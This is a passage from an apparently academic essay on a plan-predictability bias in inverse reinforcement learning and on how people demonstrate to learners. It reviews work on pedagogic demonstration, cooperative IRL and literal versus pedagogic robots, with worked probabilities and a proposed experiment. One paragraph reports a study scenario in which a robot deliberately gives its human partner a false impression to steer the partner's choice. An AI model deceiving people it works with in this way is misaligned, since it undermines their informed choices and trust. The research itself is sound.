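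Shrinking the list of options does not by itself reproduce the plan predictability bias. A learner whose list contained only the observed route would give that route a probability of 1 whatever the reward, and would learn nothing. If the learner instead compares each trip only with staying at home, where there are no bridges or parks, its first update is +0.5 for the bridge and 0 for the park, which is half the biased update. If the commuter would have preferred to stay at home, this mistake belongs to Freedman and colleagues' worst class.

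Their experiment is therefore the best available indication of how much harm this part of the bias could do. It suggests that the harm would often be zero but occasionally large. They suggest giving the learner a long list of options, since assuming too many is usually safer than leaving out real ones. A learner that considers only easily predicted plans would leave out real ones.

### When the bias would do little harm

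Double counting disappears if each goal has only one plan, because that plan has a probability of 1 given the goal, and squaring 1 changes nothing. But the biased learner can still mistake what is unavoidable for what the person likes. If the commuter had only one route to work, a correct learner would learn nothing from seeing the commuter take it, while the biased learner would conclude that the commuter likes everything along the way.

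More demonstrations help only in some cases. If each recording shows a complete path, double counting squares the probability of the data under every reward, so the best-fitting reward doesn't change. The biased learner becomes certain too soon, but with enough data it reaches the same answer as a correct one. For example, a commuter who is indifferent between left and right will eventually go right, which rules out "always left".

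When recordings stop early, however, double counting makes the error grow with each new recording. In the example of goals C and D, it raised C's probability from the correct 0.50 to 0.80 after one recording, although the actions fitted every plan equally well. After three such recordings of an agent with the same goal, the probability would reach 0.98. Dropping the normaliser has a similar effect even with complete recordings, because the learner omits it once for every demonstration, so the distortion grows as fast as the evidence.

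Variety is better protection. Suppose the learner watches the commuter in many towns where half the routes cross a bridge and half pass a park. The commuter, who doesn't care about bridges, crosses one on 50% of trips and passes a park on 10%. The standard first update is 0 for bridges and −0.4 for parks, and the biased one is +0.5 and +0.1. Both put parks 0.4 below bridges. If every feature is equally hard to avoid, the missing subtraction (0.5 here) is the same for all of them and the ranking is right. The biased learner would still choose a route with a park over a route with neither, because it assigns positive reward to every feature it has seen on the commuter's trips.

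Varied starting points do the same for goals. An observer who counts only the remaining steps favours whichever goal was closer at the start. If the agent starts 7 steps from goal A and 10 from goal B the first time, then 10 from A and 7 from B the next, combining the two paths cancels the errors exactly.

Designers could also catch part of the problem by comparing the predicted feature counts with the demonstrated ones, which are equal when maximum-entropy IRL has found its best weights. In the first town, the biased learner predicts a park on half of all trips, but the commuter never passes one, so the comparison would reveal the mistake. It would not reveal the mistaken weight on bridges, because every route in that town has a bridge and the counts agree however large the weight becomes. That error would show only in a town where the commuter can choose whether to cross a bridge.

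## Demonstrators who act in order to be understood

People who know a machine is learning from them may act differently from the commuter in the earlier examples, who was only trying to get to work, because they also want the machine to draw the right conclusion. To choose a helpful demonstration, they have to guess how the machine will interpret it. If the plan predictability bias affects that guess, it could degrade the data even for a learner whose own inference is sound.

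### Showing and doing

A pedagogic demonstration is one that the demonstrator chooses for what the learner will infer from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, model the choice as

P(path | reward) ∝ P(reward | path)^α

The right-hand side is the α-th power of the probability that an observer using ordinary inverse planning would give to the true reward. If the reward is simply a goal, this probability is the path's legibility. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows they increasingly favour the clearest path.

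In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while others acted as teachers and earned it if a partner who saw their moves did well. To reach a goal above and to the right, they could go up first or right first, but going right first also led towards another goal. The teachers took the clearer path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest, even though every path ended at the goal and so revealed it. When the goal was in the lower right corner, the teachers also swerved more often, which the model did not predict.

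In the second experiment, 58 participants walked across a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or lose them points, and they knew which were safe. Those who were teaching walked over a greater variety of safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not account for teaching, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths.

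People also learned more from these paths. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), observers' odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times as high when they watched someone who had been teaching. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

But not everyone teaches when given the chance. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. In the rounds where they played less well, they showed no clear teaching strategy.

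### What demonstrators expect of an observer

A second experiment in *Communication in Action* examined what kind of observer demonstrators have in mind. Its 80 participants crossed grids with green "jumper" tiles, which could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three times in four and weak ones once in four. Participants lost 10 points if they landed on a red tile. All of them knew how strong the jumpers were, and 41 had to convey this to a partner.

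An observer who only counts successful jumps learns as much from a safe jump as from a risky one, but an observer who thinks about intentions learns more from the risky one, because someone who knew that the jumpers were weak would be unlikely to try to leap over a red tile. People who were teaching made more jumps, and more of their jumps were risky, so they apparently expected their partner to think about intentions.

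This doesn't show whether they expected the partner to consider what else they could have done. A risky jump is worth more if the jumpers are strong, so an observer who looked only at the value of the observed jump would also conclude that they were strong. The experiments in *Showing versus Doing* have the same limitation. Going up first keeps the player away from the other goal, and stepping on an orange tile is a poor move if orange is dangerous. Both demonstrations would help a biased observer as well as an unbiased one.

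Teachers can be wrong about learners. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, told 20 people that a machine lit up when two particular blocks out of five were on top of it. Each person chose examples to teach this rule to ten others. The teachers rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7, but only half of the 200 learners could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake. The examples from 15 of the teachers would have been enough for a learner who considered only rules with one or two blocks, but only 5 teachers' examples would have been enough for a learner who also considered rules that mixed "and" with "or". Some real learners thought that the distance between the blocks mattered. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers chose good examples but did not realise how many possibilities learners would consider.

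The same difficulty arises with robots. According to *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), how well a robot learns from demonstration depends considerably on how accurately the teacher understands the way it learns. People may correct some misunderstandings with practice, since *Teaching is a Process* (2026) describes teachers adapting their signals to a robot's shortcomings.

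### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes the demonstrator acts as if no robot were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with two players, a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot the reward function and the robot a reason to learn it.

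In their example, the person first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. So doing what an expert would do alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot expects it.

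Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate by maximum-entropy IRL. Across 500 random reward functions, it did better with instructive demonstrations than with expert ones. Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and it could not distinguish rewards that led to the same best path if it assumed perfect behaviour.

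The game assumes that both players know the same prior over rewards, and the optimal pair of strategies requires them to have coordinated perfectly before the person learns the reward. The person then knows what the robot will infer from every action, and the robot knows what the person means by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

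Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the person be rational, though the robot still needs some model of how the person acts. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the game to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters and defines the robot's best strategy relative to a fixed model of the person. A bias could enter such a game through the person's idea of the robot or through the robot's model of the person.

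### A robot that expects biased observers

Nakahashi extended the cooperative game so that the robot also had private information, and tested it in the rescue task mentioned earlier, where only the robot knows which kind of pollution is worse. Only the person knew whether to rescue red or blue victims. The person and the robot took turns moving up separate road networks and never went back. Each correct rescue earned 400 points, and crossing pollution lost 100 or 10 points, depending on its kind. The 71 participants were adults in Japan.

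The four kinds of robot made different assumptions about the person. The table also gives the standard deviation of the rewards in each of three scenarios.

| The robot assumes that the person | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges its preference only from the value of its action (biased) | 296.3 | 378.4 | 266.2 |
| Compares its action with the alternatives (inverse planning) | 447.8 | 440.6 | 315.0 |
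| Already knows which pollution is worse (optimistic) | 405.6 | 376.4 | 349.4 |
| Will do whatever is worst for the robot (min-max) | 315.7 | 297.1 | 306.2 |

In scenario 1, the robot does best to wait until it learns which victims the person wants. In scenario 2, it should reveal its own preference first. In scenario 3, it should give a false impression. The person can reveal their objective in time only by going left, so the robot goes left itself, through the worse pollution, to encourage this. When the robot assumed inverse planning, 59 of the 71 participants went to the same victim on the left. With the optimistic robot, which went right, 68 went to a victim on the right.

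The robot that assumed biased observers earned the most on average in all three scenarios, and its rewards came closest to those it had predicted. Nakahashi gives the averages only in a chart. According to the dissertation, this robot's rewards also varied less than those of the inverse planning and optimistic robots, but in scenario 2 they varied slightly more than the optimistic robot's.

Nakahashi reports significance tests only for participants' ratings of how easy each robot was to work with, not for the rewards. The robot that assumed biased observers was rated significantly higher than the optimistic robot, but the inverse planning robot was not. If the standard deviations describe variation among participants, the average rewards of the robot that assumed biased observers and the inverse planning robot would have to differ by roughly 100 to 135 points, up to a third of the value of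 a victim, for the difference to be significant in an ordinary unpaired test. A paired test might detect a smaller difference.

The results fit the idea that people understand a robot better when it allows for the bias. Nakahashi built scenarios 1 and 2 so that the two theories favoured different ways for the robot to reveal its preference. But participants did not report which pollution they thought was worse, so we don't know whether the robot earned more because they understood it. People in this experiment were interpreting a robot, so the results are evidence about observers. The results are relevant to demonstrations only if people expect a learner to interpret them as they interpret others.

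### What a biased demonstrator would fail to show

If people do expect this, we can combine Ho and colleagues' teaching formula with the earlier models of observers to predict how people would demonstrate. Nobody has tested this prediction.

In the earlier example with two goals, one of the agent's first 5 steps is wasted if it wants A. A biased observer gives A a probability of 0.73, while a standard learner gives it 0.38. A demonstrator who wants to convey A and expects the learner to share the observer's bias will think they are being clear, even though the learner gives B the higher probability.

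To see whether a demonstrator would choose such a path, we can add another possible first step, which lies on the shortest path to A.

| First 5 steps | Steps left to A | Steps left to B | Probability of A, standard learner | Probability of A, biased observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path to A | 2 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Detour | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The direct path is clearer to both the standard and the biased learner. But the detour changes the standard learner's answer, whereas a demonstrator who expects a biased learner thinks it will only make that learner somewhat less confident. With α = 5, the formula predicts that a demonstrator of A will take the detour 4% of the time if they expect a standard learner and 24% of the time if they expect a biased one. The effect is reversed for a demonstrator of B, who expects the biased learner to lean towards A whatever they do and so takes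 more care than they need to. The bias should therefore make people careless when they demonstrate nearby goals and too careful when they demonstrate distant ones.

The bias could also stop people from showing what they avoid. Suppose a walker dislikes parks as much as walking 10 extra steps, and can show a learner one of two 10-step walks. On the first, the walker goes around a park when the path through it would have taken 6 steps. On the second, there is no other route. With β = 0.5 and equal priors, a standard learner assigns a probability of 0.89 to the walker disliking parks after seeing the first walk, and 0.50 after seeing the second. A biased observer stays at 0.50 in both cases, because a 10-step walk that avoids the park takes the same effort whether or not the walker dislikes parks. A demonstrator who expects such an observer has no reason to prefer the first walk, and would choose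 the second if the first took even slightly more effort.

### Is it safer to assume that people are teaching?

A learner could take into account that people sometimes teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their objective, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that they are teaching a literal robot.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with equal priors and sees a person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, assigns a probability of 0.67 to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching,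 assigns a probability of 1. If the person was not teaching, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, since it reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

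1. A teaching person with a pedagogic robot
2. A teaching person with a literal robot
3. A literal person with a literal robot
4. A literal person with a pedagogic robot

In the proof, 1 is at least as good as 2 because the pedagogic robot's strategy is by definition the best response to a teacher. 3 is at least as good as 4 because the literal robot's strategy is the best response to a literal person. The proof assumes that teaching never makes things worse for a literal robot, so 2 is at least as good as 3.

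Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the coloured-tile data from *Showing versus Doing*. The literal robot inferred rewards more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although in that case the difference was not significant. This may be partly because people vary. The teaching model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the result, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

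Milli and Dragan prove that a more accurate model of people's behaviour can lead to less accurate inferences about their rewards, because inference depends on how the probability of an action differs from one reward to another.

If people have the plan predictability bias, the assumption that teaching never harms a literal robot may not hold. Suppose people demonstrate A and B equally often, and a standard learner sees one of the two openings in the table and picks the likelier goal. It will be right 68% of the time if people just walk to their goals with β = 0.5. If they teach but expect a biased learner, it will be right 67% of the time with α = 1 and 88% with α = 5. Weak teaching of this kind can therefore be slightly worse than none, though strong teaching still helps.

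Even so, the literal assumption seems safer if the bias is real. Suppose a walker who dislikes parks demonstrates a walk through one where there is no other route. A literal learner remains undecided about whether the walker dislikes parks and has a reason to ask. A pedagogic learner would reason that someone who disliked parks would have shown a walk around one, and would wrongly lean towards concluding that this person doesn't mind them. A learner could in principle model the bias in people's teaching, but it would then rely on another assumption about people, for which the evidence is weaker than for ordinary teaching.

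### Testing the prediction

In one possible experiment, participants would learn that they lose points for crossing a park. They would then choose which of two such walks, both already recorded, to send to a partner who has to plan a route in a new town, and they would share the partner's winnings. Both walks would take 10 steps, and both maps would include a park. On one map, the path through the park would have been shorter than the walk. On the other, the park would lie off to one side, where no sensible route would pass.

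Participants who expect a standard learner should nearly always send the walk that passes up the shortcut, while those who expect a biased learner should send each walk about half the time. Participants should also predict how likely their partner is to conclude that parks take away points. According to the calculation above, the predictions for the two walks should be far apart if they expect a standard learner and equal if they expect a biased one.

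A participant might also choose badly because they never noticed the shortcut. The experimenter could highlight it on half of the maps. That should improve the choices of people who had overlooked it, but not of people who expect the learner to ignore it. The experimenter should also have the same participants guess other people's goals on the symmetrical grids described earlier. If biased teaching comes from imagining a learner like oneself, people who favour goals with little left to do should send the uninformative walk most often.
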